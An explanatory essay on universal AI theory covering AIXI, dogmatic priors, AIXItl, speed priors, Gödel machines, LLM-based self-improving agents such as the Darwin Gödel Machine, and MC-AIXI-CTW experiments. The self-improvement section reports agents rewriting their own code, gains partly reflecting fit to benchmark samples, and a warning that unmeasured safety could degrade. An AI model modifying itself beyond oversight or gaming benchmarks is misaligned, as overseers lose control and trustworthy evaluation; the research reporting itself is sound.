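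The original definition is harder to approximate because it counts only the rewards in histories that go on forever. It can also lead an agent to make strange choices. If one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 and the environment continues with no further rewards, an agent using the original definition chooses the second action. Leike and Hutter's recursive definition counts all rewards received, so an agent using it chooses the first.

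### What if the environment stops?

Environments can end because some programs in the mixture stop printing percepts. The probabilities of the possible next percepts may then add up to less than 1. Researchers have usually treated the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies and receives no further reward.

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI from rewards to more general utility functions. They know of no strong argument for interpreting the missing probability as a chance of death. It could instead represent ignorance about what happens next, and a cautious agent could then judge each policy by the worst way of assigning that probability to possible outcomes.

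In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky action gives 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The first reward has a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1. Always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3 if a stop means death. If a stop means ignorance, the risky policy is worth 4/3, because the worst continuation still gives 1 per step, the lowest reward in this environment. The two interpretations therefore rank the policies in opposite orders. They agree for ordinary rewards that are never negative and can be 0, since the worst continuation then gives no reward, as death does.

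Wyeth and Hutter also show that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events in the far future make little difference. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. For example, if an agent earns $1 - 1/t$ for first pressing a button at step $t$, it can always do better by waiting one more step.

### Bad priors

The strongest objection to AIXI is that its behavior depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, which determines program lengths. Suppose that on a different machine environment A takes 3 bits, B takes 4 and C takes 2. The shares become 2/7 for A, 1/7 for B and 4/7 for C. Over 10 steps, trying the right button has an expected reward of about 2.7, compared with 5 for always pressing left, and pressing left remains better however long the agent lives. If the true environment is B, the agent earns half of what it could have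 earned, and it never discovers this because it never tries the right button.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that such a prior can make AIXI follow almost any policy. Take a computable policy $\pi$, such as doing nothing, and an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$. Define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$, but pays 0 forever once the agent departs from it. Then give AIXI the new mixture

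$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi$$

This still gives every computable environment a positive weight, so it is a valid universal mixture. Leike and Hutter call the corresponding prior dogmatic. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent is 99% sure that departing from $\pi$ leads to permanent punishment. Following $\pi$ never produces evidence against this belief, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ make the same predictions for an agent that follows $\pi$. The expected value of departing from $\pi$ is less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so AIXI follows $\pi$ as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. If $\pi$ correctly predicts only every third bit of a sequence, AIXI will do worse than random guessing.

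Legg and Hutter's measure has the same weakness. Any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under some choice of universal machine. An AIXI built on one universal machine can also score close to the minimum on a measure based on another.

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has this property. A rival that does better than a given policy in some environment must act differently from it after some history. Another computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent acts as the given policy does and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse there, so it does not do at least as well in every environment. Pareto optimality therefore does not distinguish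 AIXI from an agent that acts at random.

### Why prediction survives a change of machine

Since one universal machine can imitate another with a program of some fixed length $c$, switching machines adds at most $c$ bits to the shortest program for any string. For a predictor, this raises the maximum number of mistakes from $K$ to $K + c$. A bad choice of machine leads to more early mistakes, but the predictor corrects its weights after each one and eventually stops making them.

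The same constant does not limit an agent's losses, because an agent sees only the results of the action it took, while a predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed. In the example with the buttons, no program's length changed by more than 2 bits. But pressing left gives a reward of 0.5 in all three environments, so an agent that keeps pressing left never gets evidence against C. A small difference in the prior can therefore halve its reward at every step.

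The difficulty arises when an agent considers rewards beyond the next one. Leike and Hutter note that an agent that maximizes only its next reward succeeds at predicting sequences on any universal machine, because the threat of later punishment doesn't affect its choices.

One response is to allow only natural machines, though it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. In 2010 Markus Müller tried weighting machines by how easily they imitate one another, and found that no stable set of weights exists. Another proposal is to accept only machines that can imitate a reference machine, and be imitated by it, with short programs. This leaves the choice of reference machine open and may not exclude much, since the dogmatic machine with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ needs only about 7 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one.

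There is some evidence that simple machines behave sensibly. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Joel Veness built a practical test by sampling random programs for a simple machine called BF. BF was the first machine they tried, and modifying it slightly did not change the overall pattern of results. They acknowledge that this is a single data point.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) instead ties the prior to available information by measuring program length on a universal computer with an oracle that represents what is accessible from a particular standpoint. The paper proves that another predictor can outperform Solomonoff's method from this standpoint only to the extent that the other predictor already contained information about the data. This helps to justify a prior for prediction, but the theorem does not cover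 agents that choose which data they see. In the button example, data would help only if it included a record of someone pressing right.

### Can an agent explore its way out?

An agent might still overcome a bad prior if it keeps exploring. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two standards. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a class, the gap between the value of its future rewards and the best achievable value shrinks to zero. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap shrinks to zero on average over time, which allows occasional serious mistakes. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI met the weak standard, but Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI does not, because it eventually stops exploring.

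Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy meets the strong standard in all computable environments, if a computable rule sets the weights of future rewards. In an environment where going up always gives a reward of 0.5 and going down always gives 0, a strongly optimal policy must eventually stop making long runs of downward moves, because they would keep lowering its value. A second environment is the same, except that after this point a long enough run of downward moves makes every further move down give a reward of 1. The policy never makes such a run, so it never encounters the difference, and its value stays at least 0.25 below the best possible. A computable deterministic policy fails even the weak standard, because some environment gives a reward of 1 for every action except the one the policy chooses.

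The first argument need not apply to a policy that acts partly at random. If the policy explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, exploration becomes arbitrarily rare but never stops. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that samples an environment from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then samples again. The paper proves that the agent's expected shortfall from the best achievable value shrinks to zero in every environment in its mixture. If the agent can also recover from its mistakes, its total loss grows more slowly than time, under minor assumptions about how it weights future rewards.

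*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents an agent called Inq that achieves strong asymptotic optimality. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more, and it considers exploratory plans of every length. Its prior contains a finite amount of uncertainty, so there is only a finite amount to learn and its exploration gradually declines toward zero. The proof assumes that the agent does not become ever more farsighted as it ages.

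These guarantees do not depend on the choice of universal machine, so they answer the objection about bad priors, but only in the long run. They put no limit on how long learning takes, and Leike and colleagues think concrete rates are probably impossible for such a large class of environments. A dogmatic prior could still make an agent act badly for longer than any real agent would last.

Exploration can also do permanent harm. In the example with the buttons, an agent that is certain to discover whether it is in B must eventually press right, and if it is in C, it will never earn anything again. It still counts as asymptotically optimal, because once it is trapped no policy could do better. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves more generally that, under an assumption about the true environment, any agent guaranteed to be asymptotically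 optimal in every computable environment will, with probability 1, end up "destroyed" or "incapacitated". The paper proposes an agent called Mentee, which is guaranteed only to approach the performance of a mentor. In a simple environment where some mistakes were permanent, Mentee did better than both its weak mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.

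## What do the computable, time-limited versions of AIXI guarantee?

No computer can compare all the programs that AIXI considers. The computable versions limit which programs they consider and then try every one of those. This approach comes from an older method for finding fast algorithms.

### Searching through all programs

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a general search method for problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, factoring a large number is hard, but you can check proposed factors by multiplying them. Levin search runs all programs in parallel and gives each program $p$ of length $\ell(p)$ bits a fraction $2^{-\ell(p)}$ of the computer's time. It checks each program's output and stops at the first correct answer.

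If some program $p$ can find and check an answer in time $T$, Levin search takes at most $2^{\ell(p)}\,T$, where $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits. If the program needs one second, this bound is about 12 days for a 20-bit program and about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> years for a 100-bit program. The multiplier $2^{\ell(p)}$ does not grow with the size of the number being factored, so computer scientists who ignore constant factors count Levin search as optimal.

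Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, eliminates most of this factor by searching through proofs as well as programs. A problem is well-defined in this sense, according to *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017), if its solutions can be proved correct and have provable time bounds that are quick to calculate. Hutter's algorithm starts with any correct program for the problem, however slow, and runs three processes at once:

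- The first gets 10% of the computer's time. It goes through all proofs, looking for one that shows that some program $p$ always gives the same answers as the original and never takes longer than a time bound $t_p$.
- The second also gets 10%. It calculates these time bounds for the current input $x$.
- The third gets 80%. It runs the program with the lowest bound found so far for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, switching whenever a program with a lower bound turns up.

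For every program $p$ that has such a proof, the total time is at most

$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

where $\mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time needed to calculate the bound. The 5 comes from the doubling schedule, which costs a factor of 4, and from the third process having only 80% of the machine (4/0.8 = 5).

The constants $d_p$ and $c_p$ depend on the program but not on the input. The constant $d_p$ is $40 \cdot 2^{\ell(p)+\ell(t_p)}$, because the second process divides its time among the bounds much as Levin search divides time among programs. It multiplies only the time needed to calculate a bound such as $2n^3$, and that calculation is usually very short.

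The additive constant $c_p$ is much larger. The first process tries every proof in order of length, so $c_p$ is at least of order $40 \cdot 2^{\ell+1}$ steps, where $\ell$ is the length of the proof in bits. Checking each proof adds a further factor of order $\ell^2$. For a proof of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, that is more than 10<sup>302</sup> steps. The algorithm repeats these steps for every input.

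Hutter's example is multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices. The standard method takes about $2n^3$ steps, and faster methods are known. If a provably correct method existed that took only $n^2 \log n$ steps, Hutter's algorithm would take at most about five times as long, even if nobody had discovered that method. This holds only for matrices so large that $c_p$ no longer matters. Hutter calls the bounds on the constants "tremendous" and presents the result partly as a warning about ignoring constants.

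The algorithm competes only with programs that have proofs. This restriction is necessary because some problems have no fastest program. Manuel Blum showed that for every program that solves such a problem, there is another that is much faster on large inputs. AIXItl has a similar restriction.

### How AIXItl works

Hutter first considered limiting the environments in AIXI's mixture to those with short, fast programs. An agent that planned in this mixture would take about $2^l$ times as long as one that planned by brute force in a single known environment, where $l$ is the maximum program length. Hutter rejected this version because it was guaranteed only to match brute-force planners, which play chess very poorly when given a realistic amount of time.

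AIXItl limits the policies instead. At each step, a policy outputs an action and a rating, which is its estimate of the total reward it can expect from then on in AIXI's mixture of environments. A policy is valid if its rating is never higher than the true expected reward, whatever has happened so far. AIXItl then works as follows:

1. It generates every string of $l_P$ bits and keeps those that are proofs that some policy is valid.
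2. It discards policies longer than $l$ bits.
3. It runs each remaining policy on the history so far, for at most time $t$. A policy that does not finish gets a rating of 0.
4. It takes the action recommended by the policy with the highest rating, receives the next percept and returns to step 3.

Without the proofs, a useless policy could take control by always giving itself a rating of a billion.

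A rating can be proved valid even though the true expected reward is uncomputable. A computer can approximate the best achievable expected reward from below, because each environment program it finds that fits the history can only add to the total. It is therefore possible to prove, for example, that a policy's expected reward is at least 3 without knowing the exact figure. With enough time, provably valid ratings can get as close as desired to the value of AIXI's own policy. Hutter therefore expects AIXItl to behave more and more like AIXI as the limits increase. If so, it would also come to share AIXI's dependence on the choice of universal machine.

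Hutter's theorem covers every policy of at most $l$ bits that takes at most time $t$ per step and has a validity proof of at most $l_P$ bits. AIXItl is "effectively" at least as intelligent as any of them. The time it takes is of order

$$l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P} \text{ for the setup, and } 2^l \cdot t \text{ for each step.}$$

Suppose $l$ is 100 bits, which is about 12 characters of text, and $t$ is one millisecond. There are about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> strings of 100 bits, so running them one after another takes about 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> seconds, or 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> years. Choosing a single action therefore takes nearly three billion times the age of the universe, and each additional bit doubles the time.

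The setup takes even longer, because a proof about a policy is normally much longer than the policy. With proofs of only 200 bits, the formula gives about 6 × 10<sup>64</sup> steps. A computer performing 10<sup>18</sup> steps per second would need about 2 × 10<sup>39</sup> years. Hutter says a direct implementation is possible at best for toy environments.

### What counts as "at least as intelligent"?

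The word "effectively" weakens the theorem considerably. One policy counts as effectively at least as intelligent as another if its claimed reward is at least as high after every possible history. A policy's claimed reward may be far below the reward it would earn.

Suppose policy A would earn 9 on average but its highest justifiable rating is 2, while policy B would earn 3 on average and outputs a rating of 3 for itself. AIXItl follows B. The theorem still holds because B has the higher rating, but the agent earns a third of what it would have earned by following A.

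Good policies may well have low ratings. A trained neural network can choose excellent moves in a game without calculating any lower bound on its expected reward. If rewards are never negative, we can make such a policy valid by having it always output a rating of 0, but AIXItl would then not follow it whenever another policy had a higher rating. Hutter doubts that complex policies can produce good actions without some process of justification, but accepts that turning this justification into a useful rating in a reasonable time may be impossible. Some valid policies may also have no proof of validity, or only a very long one.

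AIXItl can also lose reward because it chooses a policy afresh at each step. A policy might have a correct rating of 5 today because its plan will earn reward tomorrow, then get a rating of 0 tomorrow because it fails to finish its calculation. AIXItl would switch to another policy with a rating of 1 and lose the reward from the first plan. Validity therefore does not guarantee that AIXItl earns as much as the highest rating at each step. Hutter points out a related problem in chess, where it is usually very hard to take over a game from someone with a different style of play.

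Bounded optimality compares programs running on the same machine in real time. AIXItl gets up to $2^l$ times as long per step as the policies it is compared with, and the environment pauses while it computes. In Russell and Subramanian's framework, AIXItl would do nothing for 10<sup>19</sup> years, so it would lose its first chess game on time. To match those policies, it would need a machine about 10<sup>30</sup> times faster, whereas the doubling schedule needs one 4 times faster.

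Hutter would have preferred an agent that took no more time than its rivals and was at least as intelligent as each of them, but thought such an agent might not exist. Bounded optimality avoids this difficulty by requiring only the best average score, so a bounded-optimal program can do worse than a rival in some environments.

### Can a computable agent consider programs of every length?

*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2019) keeps AIXI's planning formula but describes environments in a programming language in which every program eventually finishes, such as a typed lambda calculus. The agent never has to wait for a program that runs forever, so it does not need a time limit.

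The agent does not need a limit on program length either. There are infinitely many programs, but the longer ones have so little weight that they affect only the later digits of an action's value. Katayama proves that the agent can calculate these values to any precision. If one action is worth 0.71 and another 0.64, the agent can choose between them after considering a finite number of programs.

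Exact ties between actions are still a problem, as they are for AIXI. Katayama therefore reduces each program's prior probability by a tiny random amount, which makes such ties almost impossible. The resulting agent, UCAI (Unlimited Computable AI), can choose the best action exactly, with probability 1.

A language in which every program finishes cannot express every computable function. Katayama argues that this hardly matters, because the environment only has to finish its response to one action at a time. It can still carry out a long computation over many steps by storing the intermediate results as physical objects.

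The claim in the title needs some qualification. Katayama describes AIXItl as limiting the length and running time of environment programs, which is closer to the version that Hutter rejected than to the one that selects policies by their ratings. Katayama also argues that UCAI is more powerful under a deadline, because it can skip long programs when short ones already determine the choice, and can act on the digits it has computed when time runs out. But Katayama says that the time saved is unpredictable. The theorems establish that UCAI is computable, but they don't show that it is feasible, because they put no limit on how long it takes to choose an action.

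### Making slow programs less likely

In 2002, Jürgen Schmidhuber changed the prior instead. The Solomonoff prior weights programs only by their length, so a short program that runs for a trillion years gets more weight than a slightly longer one that finishes in a second. His speed prior also gives less weight to programs that take longer to run.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study Schmidhuber's prior and propose a variant. For a string $x$, the two are

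$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x) \approx \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-2|p|}}{t(p,x)}, \qquad S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}$$

where the sums cover all programs $p$ that print $x$, and $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps they take. Schmidhuber's prior is $S_{\text{Fast}}$, and the formula for it is correct up to a constant factor. In both, a program that takes twice as long gets half the weight. Schmidhuber's prior also penalises length twice as heavily.

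Suppose program A is 10 bits long and takes about a million (2<sup>20</sup>) steps, while program B is 20 bits long and takes about a thousand (2<sup>10</sup>).

| Prior | Weight of A | Weight of B |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff | 2<sup>−10</sup> | 2<sup>−20</sup> |
| $S_{Kt}$ | 2<sup>−30</sup> | 2<sup>−30</sup> |
| $S_{\text{Fast}}$ | 2<sup>−40</sup> | 2<sup>−50</sup> |

Under $S_{Kt}$, A and B have equal weight because A's shorter length exactly offsets its longer running time. Under the other two priors, A has about a thousand times the weight of B.

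These priors are computable because very slow programs contribute almost nothing. A computer can run all programs in phases, increasing each program's time limit in every phase, and stop once the unfinished programs can no longer make a significant difference.

Filan and colleagues prove that a predictor based on $S_{Kt}$ does well on any sequence with probabilities that a program can estimate in polynomial time. After $n$ symbols, its expected loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows the true probabilities by at most

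$$2D_n + 2\sqrt{L_n D_n}$$

where $L_n$ is the loss of the informed predictor and $D_n$ grows in proportion to $\log n$. If the sequence has no randomness, the informed predictor makes no mistakes, so the number of errors grows only logarithmically. Going from a thousand symbols to a million roughly doubles the bound. Solomonoff's predictor does slightly better, since its maximum number of errors on a sequence of this kind does not grow at all.

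Schmidhuber's prior has the same logarithmic bound for deterministic sequences that a program can generate in polynomial time. For random sequences, Filan and colleagues could not prove a useful bound and suspect that none exists. A program that prints a particular series of coin flips has to contain the outcomes, and this prior applies its length penalty twice for each bit of the program.

The better predictor also takes longer to compute. The table gives the time needed to approximate each prior for a string of length $n$:

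| | $S_{\text{Fast}}$ | $S_{Kt}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Any string | Exponential in $n$ | Doubly exponential in $n$ |
| Strings from a sequence that a program can generate in polynomial time | Polynomial in $n$ | Exponential in a power of $n$ |

Neither prior is computable in polynomial time for all strings. The proof resembles the proof that AIXI is uncomputable. If a polynomial-time program could compute the predictions, another could use it to generate a sequence in which each symbol is the one to which the predictor assigns lower probability. Generating this sequence would take only polynomial time, so the predictor should make only logarithmically many errors on it, but it would get every symbol wrong.

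A predictor that learns every sequence in a class like this must therefore lie outside the class. This obstacle is more general than AIXItl's wasteful search because it applies to any predictor, however clever its design. A feasible predictor is possible if we require it to learn fewer sequences. In 1989 Vladimir Vovk showed that for any polynomial time limit fixed in advance, there is a polynomial-time predictor that learns the simple sequences computable within that limit, though it may fail on sequences that take longer to compute.

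These results concern prediction. They do not show that an agent that acts on a speed prior will avoid traps or explore enough.

### The Gödel machine

AIXItl always uses the same search procedure, even if a much faster one exists. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an agent that can replace any part of its own program, including the part that searches for improvements. The agent is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

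The machine starts with an ordinary program for acting in its environment and another that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its utility function and whatever its designer knows about the environment. While the first program acts, the second looks for new code and a proof that switching to it now would give higher expected utility than leaving the program as it is. When it finds both, the machine switches to the new code.

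In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the fridge is empty at 8:00 p.m. and the shops close at 8:30. The machine has no time to find the best route to the supermarket, but it may be able to prove quickly that setting off now is better than going hungry. It can then change that part of its plan and leave the details until later.

Schmidhuber proves that every change the machine makes is "globally optimal". Not switching programs means continuing to search, which may lead to something better, so a proof that switching now is better than not switching also shows that it is better than waiting for any later discovery. The same proof covers the switch's effects on all future changes. This is an answer to the regress in metareasoning, because the machine does not need a separate level of reasoning to approve its methods of reasoning.

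The Gödel machine is closer to bounded optimality than AIXItl is, in that its utility function can account for the resources used by every computation, even the search for proofs. Suppose a Gödel machine starts with AIXItl as its program for acting, in an environment where pressing a lever always gives a reward. AIXItl would first spend an enormous amount of time on its setup. With suitable axioms, the Gödel machine could find a short proof that it should skip the setup and start pressing the lever.

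But the theorem applies only to changes the machine makes. If the machine never finds a proof, it keeps running its initial program and uses part of its computing power for the search. Global optimality therefore does not mean that the machine will ever run the best program for its hardware.

The machine may fail to find a proof because none exists. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and these may include statements that a change would be useful. Schmidhuber accepts this limitation but replies that humans cannot do much either without a proof that a change would help. This is unconvincing as a description of engineering, because people regularly adopt improvements they have tested but cannot prove beneficial.

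The search may also take too long. Schmidhuber's design applies Levin search to programs that write proofs, which can find a long but regular proof much sooner than trying all proofs in order of length. If the right program is 100 bits long, the search can still take up to about $2^{100}$ times as long as running that program alone. The constants in AIXItl and Levin search are fixed, whereas Schmidhuber stresses that his machine can replace its search with a faster one, although the original search has to find the first replacement.

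### Testing changes instead of proving them

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no feasible version of the Gödel machine existed until powerful agents built on language models arrived. The versions based on these agents drop the requirement for proof. Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) that in practice nobody can prove whether most changes to an AI system will help. For example, an extra testing tool may seem useful for a programming agent, but whether it helps depends on how the underlying model was trained.

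The system starts with one programming agent, a language model with a small amount of code that lets it run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that have scored well and have few descendants. The agent examines its own test results, proposes an improvement and edits its code, leaving the language model unchanged. The system tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

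After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. These 2025 results came mainly from agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The system had improved its file-editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. The changes also improved the agent's performance with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%.

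The archive mattered because the path to the best SWE-bench agent included two agents that scored lower than their parents. A system that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected them. Two simpler versions of the system did worse, one that always modified the latest agent and one that always used the original agent to make the changes.

Several later systems build on this one, including the Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), which guides the search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. A real system has to estimate that value from tests.

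The Darwin Gödel Machine's instructions for self-improvement come from a procedure that it cannot change, which Zhang and her colleagues designed for programming. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can edit this procedure too. The new system's score for predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers rose from 0 to 0.71, partly because it learned to give answers in the required format, which the initial agent had failed to do. The earlier system scored 0 on the same task, or 0.59 after the researchers adapted it by hand. The difference between 0.71 and 0.59 was not statistically significant, so this is evidence that the new system can match a hand-made adaptation, but not that it is better.

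A Gödel machine with correct axioms never makes a change that lowers its expected utility. Replacing proof with testing makes self-improvement practical but removes this guarantee, because a change can score well on a sample of tasks by luck or because it suits those particular tasks. The best agent of the Darwin Gödel Machine solved 38.0% of the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search but only 30.7% of the full benchmark, while the original agent solved about 14% of both. We would expect this drop if the search had partly selected for luck or a good fit to the sample, although most of the improvement remained.

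The benchmark score also leaves out the time the search takes. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and the system had no way to decide whether another round would be worthwhile. A Gödel machine's utility function could include that time.

Tests also miss anything the benchmark does not measure. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety or robustness, self-modification could make an agent's behaviour worse over successive generations. They ran their agents in isolated environments and found no harmful behaviour.

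In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues found that improvements to the editing procedure carried over from one kind of task to another. But they say their experiments, which used unchanging language models and fixed sets of tasks, do not establish that improvement is unlimited or speeds itself up.

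## How well have working programs based on AIXI performed?

AIXItl is too slow to run because it tries every policy up to a given length. Working programs keep the outline of AIXI's formula, which combines a weighted mixture of possible environments with a search for the best plan. They replace both with methods that a computer can carry out quickly.

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) presented the first working program based on AIXI, called MC-AIXI-CTW. It plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures, and predicts with context tree weighting, which looks for patterns in recent history. The agent starts without a description of its task. In each cycle it sends an action and receives an observation and a reward, all encoded as bits.

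### What the replacements give up

Context tree weighting predicts each bit from the ones just before it. Each hypothesis is a tree that specifies which recent bits matter. For example, a tree might use only the last bit if it was a 1, but the last two bits if it was a 0. Each leaf of the tree represents one context and counts the 0s and 1s that have followed it. If a 1 has followed three times and a 0 once, the leaf predicts a 1 with probability (3 + ½)/(4 + 1) = 0.7.

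As in AIXI, simpler hypotheses get more weight, and the tree that ignores history altogether gets half of the total. There are 26 trees of depth up to three and 458,330 of depth up to five. Context tree weighting averages over all of them exactly, and the computation required grows only in proportion to the depth.

But these trees cover far fewer environments than AIXI does. Suppose an environment gives a reward at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. A short program can generate this pattern, so AIXI would learn it, but no tree of limited depth can predict it, because the gaps keep growing. Depth also limits memory. In the Pac-Man test described below, each cycle takes 26 bits and the trees look back 96 bits, which is less than four moves.

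To plan exactly, AIXI considers every sequence of actions and percepts up to its horizon. Pac-Man has 4 actions and 65,536 possible observations, so there are about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> sequences of four moves, even ignoring differences in reward. MC-AIXI-CTW instead uses a version of UCT, the bandit-based search method described earlier, and typically simulates a few hundred futures per move. As the number of simulations grows, its estimates converge to the exact values for the same horizon.

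The short horizon also weakens exploration. A planner that looks only four steps ahead would have no reason to try the right button in the earlier two-button example. Veness and colleagues therefore made their agent take random actions while it was learning.

### Mazes, poker and Pac-Man

The researchers tested the agent on eight small tasks and a larger one. They let it explore while it built its model, then turned exploration off and measured its average reward over 5,000 cycles. The table shows the resources it needed for near-optimal play on the small tasks.

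| Task | Cycles of experience | Simulations per move | Seconds per move | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 |
| 4×4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
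| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The rewards are on different scales. In biased rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays at random except that it repeats rock after winning with rock. The best strategy is to play scissors until it loses to rock, then play paper for a certain win. Scissors breaks even against random play, so the certain wins add an average of one point every four rounds, or 0.25 per round, which is what the agent scored. Kuhn poker is a two-player game with a three-card deck. Against the opponent in this test, the best possible average is 1/18, or about 0.06, and the agent matched it.

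On every small task, MC-AIXI-CTW did at least as well as two earlier general-purpose learning programs, U-Tree and Active-LZ. Veness and colleagues also replaced the tree search with a simpler planner that compared first moves by simulating random play after each one. The two planners' scores were within 0.03 of each other on six of the eight tasks. The simpler planner did somewhat worse at rock-paper-scissors (0.20) and much worse at Extended Tiger (−0.97 instead of 3.97), in which the agent must listen for a tiger while seated, then stand up before opening a door. The researchers suggest that on most of these tasks an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead.

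In the Pac-Man test, the agent had to eat food and avoid four ghosts in a 17×17 maze without seeing the whole maze. It could tell whether walls were next to it, whether a ghost or food was in its line of sight, and whether food was close enough to smell. The game has about 10<sup>60</sup> states. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, and it improved with more experience and simulations. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long, empty corridors. Nobody knows the best possible score for this version of the game, so we can't say how close the agent came to it.

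### Adding human knowledge

An agent can remember relevant facts for longer if its trees branch on yes-or-no questions about the whole history instead of on the latest bits. Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng built such an agent, Φ-AIXI-CTW, in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022). The designer supplies a large set of these questions, and the agent selects the ones that help it predict rewards.

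On four simple tasks, including biased rock-paper-scissors, the agent did as well as or better than two other methods given the same questions. The main test was an epidemic simulated on a network of 1,133 people with 5,451 links between them. At each step, the agent could do nothing, vaccinate a fifth of the population or quarantine some or all of it. Positive tests, vaccinations and quarantines all reduced its reward, and ending the epidemic earned a bonus. The researchers supplied 1,489 questions about matters such as recent actions and infection rates in different groups.

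Both rival methods failed to improve with experience, while Φ-AIXI-CTW learned to end the epidemic. When vaccines were weak, it used quarantine almost all the time. When they were stronger, it mostly vaccinated and used quarantine occasionally. But it kept paying to vaccinate people who had already had two doses, although further doses had no effect. None of the questions gave it enough information to discover this. When it selected questions with a standard method instead, its performance did not improve and even declined.

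A designer may not know in advance which knowledge the agent will need. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023) describes a later design, DynamicHedgeAIXI, that lets a person give the agent new models of the environment while it runs. A model loses weight each time it predicts a reward badly, so a new model with a full initial weight would have an unfair advantage over models with a long record. DynamicHedgeAIXI therefore treats a new model as if it had predicted exactly as well as the agent did up to the time the model was added.

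Suppose the agent has one model, which has given each of the last ten rewards a probability of 0.5. Its weight has fallen to about 0.001, and a new model starts with the same weight. If the new model gives each of the next five rewards a probability of 0.9 while the old one still gives 0.5, the new model ends up with about 19 times as much weight (1.8<sup>5</sup>). The agent can also discard old models to save memory. In tests that included epidemic control, the agent adapted quickly when useful models arrived.

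This agent saves planning time by valuing each action separately in each model, assuming it will follow that model's own policy afterwards. This shortcut can remove the incentive to explore. In the two-button example with 10 steps, suppose each environment is paired with its best policy. The agent then values pressing left at 6.3 and right at 5.4. Its value for left is too high because it assumes that in environment B it will switch to the right button after one press, even though pressing left doesn't reveal which environment it is in. The agent therefore keeps pressing left and earns 5, while AIXI would correctly expect 5.4 from trying the right button.

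### Predicting one's own actions

Planning afresh at every step discards the work of earlier searches. Game-playing systems such as AlphaZero and MuZero reduce this waste by training a neural network to predict the moves their search would choose. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) describes a theoretical agent, Self-AIXI, that takes this idea further by replacing the search with self-prediction.

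Self-AIXI has a mixture $\xi$ of possible environments, as AIXI does, and also a mixture $\zeta$ of policies that it might be following. After history $h$, it takes the action

$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_a Q_\xi^\zeta(h,a)$$

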